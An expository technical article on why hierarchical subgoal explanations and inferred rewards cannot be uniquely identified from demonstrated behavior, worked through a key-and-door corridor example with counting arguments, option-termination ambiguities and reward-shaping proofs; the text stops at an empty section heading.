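# Non-identifiability of hierarchical subgoal explanations of demonstrated behavior

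## Subgoals, options and what non-identifiability means

A hierarchical subgoal explanation accounts for what an agent did by the intermediate aims it pursued on the way to a final one, and by larger aims that group the smaller ones. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and cognitive science infer such explanations from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of an agent's states and actions. These explanations can be what statisticians call non-identifiable, meaning that several fit the demonstrations equally well and collecting more demonstrations of the same kind does not help to choose between them.

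In a small example, a corridor has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, with a key in cell 4 and a locked door at cell 7. A demonstrator starts in cell 0 and walks ten steps to the right. It picks up the key by entering cell 4, and the door opens for anyone who holds the key, so the record contains only ten moves to the right.

Three different explanations would lead to the same ten moves. The demonstrator may have wanted to reach the exit at cell 10, and the key and the door happened to lie on the way. It may have had three aims, first the key, then the door, then the exit. Or it may have followed a nested plan, "get the key" and then "leave", where leaving consisted of "open the door" and "reach the exit".

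The choice between equally good explanations matters to anyone who wants to use one elsewhere, because reward functions that explain an agent's behavior equally well can lead to completely different behavior once the environment changes (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024). An observer can also misread what the agent values. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of a traveler who chooses between walking and a taxi because those are familiar skills, and never considers borrowing a friend's bicycle, which might be faster. An observer who ignores that way of planning could conclude that the traveler enjoys sitting in taxis.

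### Options, boundaries and likelihood

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. In the corridor, a state is the demonstrator's cell and whether the demonstrator holds the key. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) pose inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior.

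A reward function has no steps or levels, so most of the literature represents them with options. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a temporally extended skill with three components. The initiation set contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy selects actions while the option runs. The termination function gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. In the paper's example of opening a door, the agent can start the option where there is a door, the policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and the option ends when the door is open. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, and an option may choose among other options, which creates deeper hierarchies.

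A boundary is a time step at which one option ends and the agent chooses another. Depth is the number of levels at which actions combine into options and options combine into larger options. A flat explanation has one goal or policy and no intermediate level. The three accounts of the corridor compare as follows.

| Explanation | Subgoals | Boundaries | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | None before the exit | None | 0 |
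| Sequence | Key, door, exit | After moves 4 and 7 | 1 |
| Nested plan | Key, door, exit, with the last two grouped as "leave" | After moves 4 and 7; only move 4 also separates the larger parts | 2 |

"Subgoal" is a looser word than "option", and authors use both inconsistently, as *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out. That paper defines a subgoal as a state that the agent must visit in pursuit of a major goal, which makes every cell between 0 and 10 a subgoal of the corridor, since the agent cannot skip any of them. This definition describes the task, but explaining a demonstrator requires a narrower notion, a state or condition that the demonstrator aimed at, and the ten moves do not show aims. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) makes the narrower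 notion precise by giving each subgoal its own reward function, which in the simplest case is positive at a single state and zero everywhere else.

What remains is to say how well an explanation fits. Its likelihood is the probability it gives to the recorded demonstration. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the process that is supposed to lie behind the record. At each time step a random draw from the termination function settles whether the current option ends. If it does, the agent draws a new option from a high-level policy. It then draws an action from the policy of the option now running, and the environment moves to the next state. The observer gets the states and actions, but neither the options nor the terminations. To compute the likelihood, the observer therefore has to add up all the hidden option sequences that could have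 produced the record:

P(τ | θ) = Σ P(τ, ω | θ), summed over ω,

where τ is the demonstration, θ the explanation with all its settings, and ω one hidden sequence of options. Cundy and Filan illustrate the sum with a simulated taxi driver on a grid. When the driver arrives at a certain cell, it may have chosen every step separately, or it may have chosen "go to that cell" once. Both histories enter the sum, and the number of such histories can grow exponentially.

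### Equal probability for every demonstration

Two explanations θ and θ′ are observationally equivalent if P(τ | θ) = P(τ | θ′) for every demonstration τ that could occur, not just the one on record. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *identification*, call a model identifiable if no two distinct structures in it are observationally equivalent. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give the same condition in its usual statistical form, that the mapping from parameters to distributions is injective, so different parameters always produce different distributions. An explanation is non-identifiable when this condition fails, and the explanations that share its distribution form its equivalence class.

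Dufour and Hsiao also define identifiability for a single feature of a structure. A feature is identifiable if it is the same in all equivalent structures, so an observer may well learn one feature while the rest of the structure remains undetermined. The three accounts of the corridor differ about the key, but in all three the demonstrator's last goal is cell 10. Most of the interesting results about hierarchies concern individual features.

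Whether the three accounts would still be equivalent if the demonstrator made mistakes depends on how one assumes mistakes arise. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (Nakahashi et al., 2015) describes an agent that must achieve its subgoals in a fixed order. Each action costs 2, there is no discounting, and the destination pays 100 once all the subgoals are achieved. Suppose a walker with these payoffs is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β sets how reliably the walker prefers the better action. From cell 5, with the key in hand, a step to the right is worth 100 − 5 × 2 = 90, while a step to the left wastes two moves and is worth 86. This gap of 4 is the same whether or not the walker counts the door as a subgoal, because it must pass the door either way. The three accounts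 also agree at cell 2, before the key, where the values are 84 and 80, and at cell 0, where the gap is 2 because a step to the left hits the wall and wastes only one move.

So in each cell, the walker steps right with the same probability under all three explanations. This also holds for walks with detours, since every route from cell 0 to cell 10 passes through cells 4 and 7. The three explanations are fully observationally equivalent for walks that start in cell 0.

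The result changes with the choice rule. Šošić and colleagues use a similar exponential rule but discount future reward. If each subgoal pays the same reward once, on arrival, and γ is 0.9, then at cell 1 the advantage of stepping right over stepping left is about 1.9 times as large for a walker heading for cell 4 as for one heading for cell 10 (the ratio is 0.9 to the power −6). A walker with three subgoals would step back less often as it neared each one and more often just after reaching it, whereas a walker with one goal would step back less and less often all the way. Over many walks, an observer who trusts this model could infer the subgoals from the pattern of backward steps. This inference depends on the assumed link between distance and error, and a demonstrator who never steps back provides no evidence for it. Lewbel (2018) points out in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification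 in econometrics, that identification always requires a model, even in purely experimental settings. A claim that a method "recovers" subgoals is therefore incomplete unless it includes the method's assumptions about choice.

### Small samples, poor search and new names

An observer can fail to settle on a hierarchy for more ordinary reasons, and these call for different remedies.

Non-identifiability is different from a shortage of data. Lewbel describes the study of identification as logically prior to estimation. It asks what one could learn from unlimited data of the kind at hand. A thousand more walks from cell 0 would give a more precise estimate of how often the demonstrator steps backwards, but under the undiscounted rule they would not help separate the three explanations. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts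 and colleagues (2022) stress that several reward functions often fit equally well even in the limit of infinite data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not determine the reward. One way to change the reward without changing optimal behavior is potential shaping, which adds to the reward the discounted change in some function of the state.

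Poor search can be hard to distinguish from non-identifiability in practice. Programs that fit hierarchies usually improve a first guess step by step, and they can stop at one solution when a better one exists. A better optimizer helps in that case, but if two explanations tie for the highest likelihood, which one even a perfect optimizer returns will depend on its starting point.

An experiment in *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) shows how easily one could confuse the two. It compares five methods for dividing a demonstration into skills. One of them, BN-IRL, infers subgoals only from how well each action suits a candidate subgoal. It put most of the demonstration under one skill whose subgoal was the last state, and its frame-wise accuracy was 41.8, against 89.3 for the method that the paper proposes. Under BN-IRL's likelihood, those actions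 did appear to head for the last state, so a longer search might have changed little, even though the result looks like that of a program that got stuck. This result corresponds to the one-goal account of the corridor. The proposed method uses a different likelihood, suited to finding a sequence of separable skills, so at least part of its advantage came from an added requirement about what skills are like.

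Non-identifiability is harmless when explanations differ only in their labels. A program may call the walk to the key "option 1" in one run and "option 3" in the next, but the explanation is the same. Three options can be labeled in six ways, all with the same likelihood, and numbering them by order of first use removes the difference. Renaming options cannot turn the sequence into the nested plan, because only the nested plan contains "leave".

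### Which subgoal, which boundary, how many levels

The ambiguity that survives these distinctions has three parts, and evidence that removes one of them often leaves the others alone.

The observer may not know which subgoal the demonstrator had. A walker who aimed at cell 3, 4 or 5 would have made the same moves, though cell 4 is a natural candidate because the key is there. Even if cell 4 is right, the aim could have been to hold the key or just to stand in that cell. An observer who prefers the cells that people find meaningful is relying on knowledge of keys and doors, because the ten moves give no reason for that preference.

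Where an option ends is a separate question from what its subgoal is, although many models tie the two together by ending an option exactly when the agent reaches its subgoal. A walker might set out for the door and reconsider at cell 5. Sutton and colleagues note that an option that would have chosen the same actions as another but terminated one step later is formally a different option. An observer cannot tell two such options apart from the actions.

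In *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for boundaries between skills in Minecraft recordings by training a model to predict the player's next action and marking the moments when its error jumps. They assume that a player who changes skill tends to do something that would have been improbable under the old one, and they concede that a switch without a surprising action is inherently hard to identify. Crafting an item, for instance, involves no abrupt mouse movement, and for such cases they can add the game's event log. In the corridor, the next move is always to the right, so the prediction error would never jump and the method would miss a boundary at cell 4.

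Knowing every subgoal does not settle the depth of the hierarchy. The sequence and the nested plan share all their subgoals and all the boundaries between their smallest parts, so an observer who learned these would still not know whether "open the door" and "reach the exit" belonged together. A flat alternative is also always available in a sense, because Sutton and colleagues show that any policy over options determines a flat policy over actions. That flat policy usually has to depend on the history since the agent started, as well as on the current state. Optimal behavior does not require the history. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) note in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, that primitive actions alone can always represent an optimal policy.

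Calling a hierarchy non-identifiable presupposes that the demonstration has a true hierarchy, which is the structure that produced the behavior. This may differ from the structure of the task. Cundy and Filan read Nakahashi and colleagues as placing the hierarchy in the task, whereas they themselves suppose that human planners impose it as a shortcut. In their taxi example, a driver might reach a landmark by first driving to a familiar workplace one cell beyond it and then turning back. Studying the map would not reveal this decomposition.

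The hierarchy that produced a behavior may also differ from the most useful one. Klissarov and colleagues write that it is still unclear what constitutes good structure, and they judge candidates by how they help a learner, such as through faster exploration or easier transfer to new tasks. Deng and colleagues call the concept of a skill ill-defined. A hierarchy can do well by such standards even if it did not produce the demonstrated behavior. Šošić and colleagues report that their subgoal model predicted an expert's behavior better than its competitors even when the expert's real reward was spread densely over the states and the subgoal assumption was false. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that the expert actually had the inferred subgoals.

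A demonstrator may also have no hierarchy. A machine that looks up its current cell in a table where every entry is "right" would produce the corridor demonstration without aiming at the key, the door or the exit. The sequence and the nested plan would both be wrong explanations of that machine, however well they fit the demonstration.

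## How to construct many hierarchies that fit one demonstration

The corridor walk has far more explanations than the three compared so far. An observer can construct them by hand, starting by grouping its ten moves in different ways.

### Counting the groupings

Ten moves have nine gaps between them. With one level of grouping, each gap is either a boundary or not, so there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to cut the walk into segments. Dividing it into key, door and exit is one of these ways, with boundaries in the fourth and seventh gaps.

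A second level joins these segments into larger ones. A larger segment cannot end in the middle of a smaller one, so each gap now has three possibilities: no boundary (0), a boundary between smaller segments only (1), or a boundary at both levels (2). The nested plan, "get the key" and then "leave", has the labels 0 0 0 2 0 0 1 0 0. There are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible rows of labels. With more levels, each gap's label is the highest level at which it is a boundary, so three levels allow 4⁹ = 262,144 rows. Adding a level increases the count more for longer walks. Twenty moves allow 524,288 groupings with one level and about 1.16 billion with two.

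Some of these rows describe a hierarchy with fewer levels than it seems to have. In 512 of the 19,683 rows, no gap has the label 1, so the smaller and larger segments coincide and the second level adds nothing. In other rows, every smaller segment is a single move, or one larger segment covers the whole walk. Removing all three kinds of row leaves 18,150, so redundant levels account for little of the increase.

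One can also ignore the numbering of levels and ask only which moves belong together. There are 103,049 ways to put brackets around parts of a row of ten symbols, nested to any depth, with at least two members in every pair of brackets. This is one of the Schröder–Hipparchus numbers, and Plutarch credits the astronomer Hipparchus with it. It is smaller than the count for three levels because different rows of labels can produce the same brackets. For example, the four moves to the key form one group whether the lower level also treats them as one segment or as four single moves.

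### From a grouping to an explanation

An explanation assigns probabilities to all demonstrations and to all hidden histories of the walk. A grouping is only one such history, so a large number of groupings is not enough to make an explanation non-identifiable.

Suppose the walker has a single option, "step right", which ends with probability one half after each move. Whenever it ends, the walker chooses it again. Each of the nine gaps between moves is a boundary with probability one half, so each of the 512 groupings has probability 1/512. All of them belong to the same explanation. An observer who cannot tell which grouping occurred is missing a fact about that walk, but may know everything about how the walker makes decisions.

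Two groupings yield observationally equivalent explanations only if their options predict the same actions with the same probabilities. Some records rule this out. For example, a walker might cross cell 5 twice, stepping right the first time and left the second, with nothing else in the state changed. A single option running throughout, with a policy that depends only on the state, would give these two moves a joint probability of at most 1/4. Two options with a boundary between the visits can give them probability 1, so a grouping without a boundary there fits worse.

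Restricting the options also rules out groupings. If the observer assumes that every option ends at the key, the door or the exit, only the fourth and seventh gaps can be boundaries, which leaves 4 of the 512 groupings.

Without such restrictions, the corridor allows all of them. Each way of cutting the walk into segments corresponds to a list of intermediate cells, such as 2, 3 and 8, and a walker who heads for these cells in turn always steps right. Under the undiscounted Boltzmann rule, the lists also give the same rate of backward steps, for the same reason as the original three explanations. All 512 lists are therefore observationally equivalent for walks from cell 0, although other assumptions about noisy choice can distinguish them.

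The same choice arises when programs learn skills from recordings. *Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a single skill for an entire recording and a separate skill for each time step can both reproduce the data perfectly, and trained models sometimes end up with such degenerate skills.

### Changes that leave the fit exact

The corridor is unusually permissive because only one direction makes progress. In other environments, an observer can still turn one explanation into another without changing the probability of any demonstration, under certain conditions.

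One such change moves a subgoal further along the same path, for example from cell 4 to cell 5. The change is safe if every way of continuing the task passes through the new subgoal and the actions on the way there stay the same. It would fail if cell 4 had a side exit, because a walker who aimed at cell 4 could then leave by that exit, while one who aimed at cell 5 would have to go past it.

The boundary between two options can also move without changing their policies. Suppose option A takes the walker to the door and option B takes it to the exit, and both step right with the same probability in cells 4, 5 and 6. Control can then pass from A to B in any of these cells. The switch could also be random. For example, A could end with probability 0.3 in cell 4, with probability 0.5 in cell 5 if it is still running, and with certainty in cell 6. Any other values between 0 and 1 would work in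 place of 0.3 and 0.5, so there are infinitely many equivalent explanations with just one level of options, far more than the 512 groupings. The switch only has to happen before the walker reaches a state where A and B would act differently.

Another change replaces an option with two exact copies and divides the original's chance of selection between them, in proportions that may differ from state to state. This goes beyond renaming, because the new explanation has one more option. Zhang and Paschalidis (2020) observe in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM* that the number of options is usually unknown in practice. A popular solution is to choose it by cross-validation, which compares how well models with different numbers of options predict demonstrations they were not fitted to. Cross-validation cannot detect an exact copy, because the copy leaves every prediction unchanged,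 so a preference for fewer options must rest on another criterion.

### Why every hierarchy fits inside a deeper one

None of these changes affects the depth of the hierarchy. Changing the depth exactly requires a rule for how several levels of options run together, and *Learning Abstract Options* (Riemer, Liu and Tesauro, 2018) provides one. The highest policy chooses the largest option. The next policy chooses a smaller option, given the state and the larger option now running, and so on down to the lowest policy, which chooses an action. Each time an option ends, the option above it can end too, but a larger option can never end while a smaller one inside it is still running. N policies give a depth of N − 1, so one policy is a flat agent and two are the ordinary arrangement of options and actions.

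Take any explanation of depth d and add an option at the top called "do the whole task". Its internal policy is the old highest policy, and its probability of ending is 0 in every state. A new highest policy selects it with probability 1. The agent starts this option once, and every later choice has the same probability as before. For each hidden history ω of the old explanation θ there is one corresponding history ω′ of the new explanation θ′, and

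P(τ, ω′ | θ′) = 1 × P(τ, ω | θ),

where the factor 1 stands for the certain choice of the new option and its certain continuation. Summing over the histories gives P(τ | θ′) = P(τ | θ) for every demonstration τ. The new explanation has depth d + 1.

One can also insert a level between the lowest policy and the actions by creating, for each action, an option that takes the action once and then ends. Where the old lowest policy chose "right" with probability 0.7, its replacement chooses the option "right, once" with probability 0.7. That option ends after one step, so the option above it has the same opportunities to end as before. To insert a level between two levels of options, one can wrap each smaller option in a middle option that only starts it and ends when it ends.

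Let D(d) stand for all the probability distributions over demonstrations that hierarchies of depth d can produce. Either construction proves that

D(0) ⊆ D(1) ⊆ D(2) ⊆ …

Allowing another level therefore never lowers the best achievable likelihood, and no number of demonstrations can show that an agent had at most two levels. Demonstrations can sometimes show that an agent had at least one level, but only if we assume that a flat policy depends on the current state alone and has no memory. Under that assumption, a flat policy could not have made the walker step right and then left in cell 5 with certainty, whereas two options could.

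The observer can also add boundaries to an extra level. To do this, the observer makes two copies of "do the whole task" and lets the agent switch between them, with any probability, whenever a smaller option ends. Switching does not affect the actions because both copies contain the same plan. The explanation can therefore have a boundary between large options after the key, after the door, or nowhere.

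An observer could reasonably refuse to count options that never end, last one step or duplicate others. This rule removes these constructions but does not determine how to group the remaining subgoals. Sutton and colleagues define the composition of two options as an option that runs the first until it ends, then runs the second. The key and the door can form one composite option, the door and the exit can form one, or all three can stay separate. Each composite does something and lasts longer than its parts, and in the corridor all three arrangements produce the same walk.

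### Ending an option and choosing it again

If the observer could see which option was running at each step, all of these ambiguities would shrink except one. The observer still could not tell an agent that ends an option and immediately chooses it again from an agent that continues it.

In the standard framework, the higher level chooses an option based on the state alone. Zhang and Paschalidis use this rule, as does *DDCO* (2017), a method for learning robot skills from demonstrations. The agent can therefore choose the option that has just ended. For a fixed state, let eᵢ be the probability that option i ends there, and cⱼ the probability that the higher level then chooses option j. The probability that option i ends and a different option j starts is eᵢcⱼ. Option i remains active with probability (1 − eᵢ) + eᵢcᵢ, where the first term is the probability that it continues and the second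 that it ends and is chosen again. *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, 2022) combines ending and choosing in the same formula.

Suppose there are two options, and in this state option 1 gives way to option 2 with probability 0.2, while the reverse switch has probability 0.1. The observer knows both numbers exactly. They require

e₁c₂ = 0.2 and e₂c₁ = 0.1, with c₁ + c₂ = 1.

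If the agent chooses option 1 with probability c₁ = 0.5, the ending probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. If c₁ = 0.25, they are about 0.267 and 0.4. Any value of c₁ from 0.1 to 0.8 has a solution.

| Chance of choosing option 1 | Option 1 ends with probability | Option 2 ends with probability | Average steps before option 1 ends, if the state stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.222 | 1 | 4.5 |
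| 0.25 | 0.267 | 0.4 | 3.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |

In every row, the agent follows option 1 for an average of five steps before it changes to option 2. The rows differ in how often it reconsiders during those steps. In the last row it makes a new decision at every step, and in the first it usually makes none until shortly before the change. Even with unlimited data of this kind, an observer cannot determine how long the skill lasts or how many decisions the agent made. How often the agent reconsiders can be chosen separately for each state where both switches occur.

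The problem also arises in hidden semi-Markov models, where an unobserved state lasts for a random time before another replaces it. Johnson and Willsky (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, note that if a state can follow itself, the duration distributions no longer directly describe how long the state lasts. They therefore rule out self-transitions, even though allowing them would simplify the computation. *Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Fully Functional Time Series* (2026) still follows this convention.

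Under the convention, the two options above have ending probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and when one ends, the other must start. This answer is definite only because the observer chose a convention that selects it from the equivalence class. The convention would give the wrong answer for a worker who packs ten boxes with a skill called "pack a box", because the worker ends and restarts that skill nine times and the convention merges all ten uses into one.

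The ambiguity may also explain why the options inferred in *Discovering hierarchies using Imitation Learning from hierarchy aware policies* (2018) did not resemble the expert's known options, even when imitation improved. The inferred options had termination probabilities too high for them to run for long, so the experimenters scaled these probabilities down before training a new higher-level policy. Frequent termination does little harm to the fit when the higher level can choose the same option again.

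### When three options settle the question

With three options the ambiguity can disappear. Suppose that the observer knows all six switching probabilities in a state:

| From | To option 1 | To option 2 | To option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | – | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Option 2 | 0.25 | – | 0.10 |
| Option 3 | 0.10 | 0.06 | – |

The higher level chooses based only on the state, so its choice probabilities are the same whichever option has just ended. After option 1 ends, it chooses option 2 one and a half times as often as option 3. After option 2 ends, it chooses option 1 two and a half times as often as option 3. Since the three choice probabilities must add up to 1, they can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for options 1, 2 and 3. Dividing the probability of switching from one option to another by the probability of choosing the new option gives the only possible ending probability for the old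 one: 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4 for option 1, 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 for option 2, and 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.2 for option 3.

This argument holds for any larger number of options. With K options, each state has 2K − 1 unknowns (K ending probabilities and K − 1 free choice probabilities) and K(K − 1) known switching probabilities. Two options give three unknowns and two known probabilities, while three options give five unknowns and six known probabilities. The observer can use the sixth to test the assumption that the higher level looks only at the state. Exits from option 3 go to options 1 and 2 in the ratio 0.5 to 0.3, as the assumption requires. If the ratio had been different, the observer could have rejected the assumption.

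The result holds only if all the switches are possible. If options 1 and 2 never ended in this state, the observer would see only the exits from option 3 and could not tell from them how often the agent restarts option 3. In most tasks few options end in any given state, and the corridor has only one that ends at the key. The observer also has to know which option is running before and after each step. *Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (2021) emphasizes that a hierarchical policy corresponds one-to-one to the frequencies of states, actions and options together, but not to the frequencies of states and actions alone.

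Two options can also be enough to rule out a rival hierarchy if the observer assumes that the same numbers apply in different states. Zhang and Paschalidis test their method on four states in a row, with one option that heads for the left end and one that heads for the right. One number, whose true value is 0.6, sets the probabilities of choosing each option in every state, and another, whose true value is 0.8, sets the probabilities of ending them. Apart from a small amount of random switching that the model adds, the left-heading option switches to the right-heading one in the leftmost state with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the reverse switch has probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Values of 0.2 for choosing and 0.4 for ending would produce the same two probabilities. In the next state, however, the left-heading option switches with probability 0.08 under the true values and 0.48 under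 the rival values, so behavior there can distinguish them.

Zhang and Paschalidis's theorem assumes a form of identifiability and does not prove that such a solution is unique in general. It guarantees convergence only if each round of the algorithm reduces the distance between a nearby estimate and the truth by a fixed factor κ < 1. This convergence condition already excludes the ambiguity about endings, because the algorithm would stay at a different set of values with the same likelihood instead of moving toward the truth. They say that the condition is hard to verify in practice, and they could not verify it for their own example. In that example, the average error at first fell exponentially on records of 5,000 to 10,000 steps, which is consistent with the theorem, but the model had only three unknown parameters.

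### How another level brings the ambiguity back

The three-option example had a unique solution at depth one. We can add a level by placing each option inside its own larger option, which keeps restarting the smaller one until the larger one ends. The highest policy then chooses the next larger option based only on the state, with the same probabilities as before, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Under the rule of Riemer and colleagues, the agent leaves option 1 only if the smaller option ends and the larger one then ends too. If these events have probabilities e₁ and E₁, the agent switches to option 2 with probability e₁E₁ × 0.3. To match the observed 0.12, e₁E₁ must be 0.4. The smaller option may end with probability 0.8 and the larger with 0.5, or the other way around, or the smaller with 0.4 and the larger with probability 1, and all of these give the same switching probabilities. With the extra level,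 a continuum of solutions fits where only one did before, even though the options still do different things and the observer still sees which of the three is running.

The larger option has this effect because it stores which smaller option ran last. Letting the higher policy's choice depend on the previous option gives the same result without a new level. Its preferences after option 1 then no longer have to match its preferences after option 2, so the comparison that solved the three-option example can't be used. The total probability of leaving option 1 is 0.2, but its ending probability can be anything from 0.2 to 1.

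| Option 1 ends with probability | Then choose option 1 again | Then choose option 2 | Then choose option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The same is true of every option that the agent sometimes leaves, however many options there are. With K options, each state has K ending probabilities and K(K − 1) free choice probabilities, which is K more than the number of switching probabilities. A ban on restarting removes exactly K free probabilities. *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) imposes this ban on its K hidden states, which correspond to the options here, and counts K(K − 2) free probabilities for choosing the next hidden state. Adding one ending probability for each hidden state gives K(K − 1), which equals the number of switching probabilities.

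Some methods for learning options avoid the problem by omitting the termination function. Chen and colleagues use a single network that takes the state and the previous option and outputs the next option, so ending one option and choosing the next are not separate decisions. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does the same and samples an option at every time step. Such a model can represent a switch from one option to another, but not the moment when the worker finishes one box and begins the next using the same option.

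Jiang and colleagues keep an explicit boundary variable and let the choice of skill depend on the previous skill. This combination leaves skill endings undetermined. Their method penalizes the information needed to transmit the skill at each boundary. When two explanations differ only in how often skills restart, the penalty favors the one with fewer restarts, so the preference for long skills comes from the penalty and not from the demonstrations.

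If the higher level's choice of the next option can depend on the previous one, an observer can also remove levels from the explanation. Suppose an agent has three larger options and four smaller ones that can run inside any of them. The observer can treat each of the twelve pairs as a single option. The current pair determines the action probabilities in each state, and the current pair and the next state together determine the probabilities of the next pair. This depth-one explanation gives every demonstration the same probability as the original depth-two explanation. When this kind of memory is allowed, the observer therefore cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the agent had more than one level of options.

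## Proofs that rewards do not separate waypoints from goals

The constructions so far rearranged options and left the demonstrator's rewards alone. The key is a goal if the walker values it for its own sake, and a mere waypoint if that value is zero. Several theorems about inverse reinforcement learning show that behavior in one environment generally does not determine such values.

### Moving a reward from the exit to the key

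Potential shaping takes any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. Over a whole walk through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next one. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, as long as Φ is zero wherever a walk can end. The walker cannot change where it started, so the best plan stays the best. The same cancellation from any later state s changes the value of every action by −Φ(s). The differences between action values stay the same, so a Boltzmann-rational walker also makes each mistake with the same probability.

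In the undiscounted corridor, each step has a reward of −2 and the exit has a reward of 100. If Φ is 0 before the walker picks up the key, 30 while it holds the key, and 0 after it leaves, shaping adds 30 to the reward for picking up the key and subtracts 30 from the reward for exiting. Changing the value of Φ while the walker holds the key changes how much reward moves from the exit to the key.

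| Pay for the key | Pay at the exit | What the walker appears to want |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | The exit, with the key as a waypoint |
| 30 | 70 | Both |
| 100 | 0 | The key |

All three walkers behave identically. Even the last one continues to the exit after it has the key, because it receives a penalty of 2 for every further step until it leaves.

With discounting, a small penalty at each step also helps cancel the bonus. If γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 while the walker holds the key, picking it up adds 9 to the reward, each of the next five steps subtracts 1, and the last step subtracts 10. Discounted back to the start, the bonus is 6.56, the five small penalties total −2.69, and the last penalty is −3.87, so the sum is zero.

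A bonus that is never cancelled can change behavior. If the walker could put the key down and pick it up again, it might do so forever to keep collecting the bonus. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that do not come from a potential. It also gives methods for building potentials from subgoals, which help a program learn by rewarding it at subgoals without changing the behavior it learns. But an observer cannot detect such a bonus from demonstrations, because it leaves the behavior unchanged.

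Ng and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve optimal policies is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. In a particular environment, more changes can preserve them, and Skalse and colleagues characterize the full set. In the corridor, for example, the walker cannot put the key down and cannot leave without it. Without discounting, a bonus for picking up the key would therefore leave the optimal policies unchanged even if it were never subtracted later.

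### How much one environment determines

A demonstrator that never errs reveals only which action is best in each state. Cao and colleagues study a more informative demonstrator, which maximizes its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices. Entropy measures how evenly the choices are spread over the actions. This "soft-optimal" demonstrator takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so its action frequencies also reveal how much better one action is than another.

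Even so, the reward stays open. Take the observed policy π and any function v of the state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function makes π soft-optimal and makes v(s) the total that the agent can expect from state s onward:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a].

The frequency of an action depends on the sum of its immediate reward and the value of what follows. An observer who knows the frequencies therefore still has to guess how much of this sum is immediate reward and how much is later value. Replacing v₁ with v₂ in the formula changes the reward by a shaping term with Φ = v₁ − v₂, averaged over the possible next states.

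One can also count the unknowns. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state.

If v is zero everywhere, the reward is λ log π(a | s). In the corridor, this describes a walker that likes stepping to the right and attaches no value to the key, the door or the exit. Cao and colleagues remark that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume this kind of myopic demonstrator. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same partial identifiability, uses a least-squares criterion to select one member of the family, and analyzes how well it can be estimated.

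*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to infinite sets of states and actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Two rewards produce the same distribution over demonstrations exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and changes on events that have probability zero. In a finite environment, a soft-optimal agent gives every action some probability, so it has some chance of reaching every place the environment allows, whatever its reward. The probability-zero events therefore include standing behind a locked door, but not standing in a corner the agent dislikes.

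In this version, the potential can change from step to step but must be zero after the last step. Behavior near a deadline can therefore reveal a difference in rewards that shaping would otherwise hide. Suppose the walker is in cell 3 with one step left. If only the exit gives a reward, the walker has no reason to prefer right to left, but if the key gives a reward of 30, it will usually step right.

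Cao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, assuming that the reward function is the same at every step and that the observer knows both the payoff at the deadline and how the agent's policy changes as the deadline approaches. The reward is then identifiable up to a constant in any deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state in time. The corridor qualifies if the deadline is at least eleven steps away, since bumping into the wall keeps the walker in cell 0. But the observer needs walks that run out of time in many different places, and a record of one walker walking to the exit contains none. Observing the same agent under a second discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment can also identify the reward.

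### Separate rewards for separate segments

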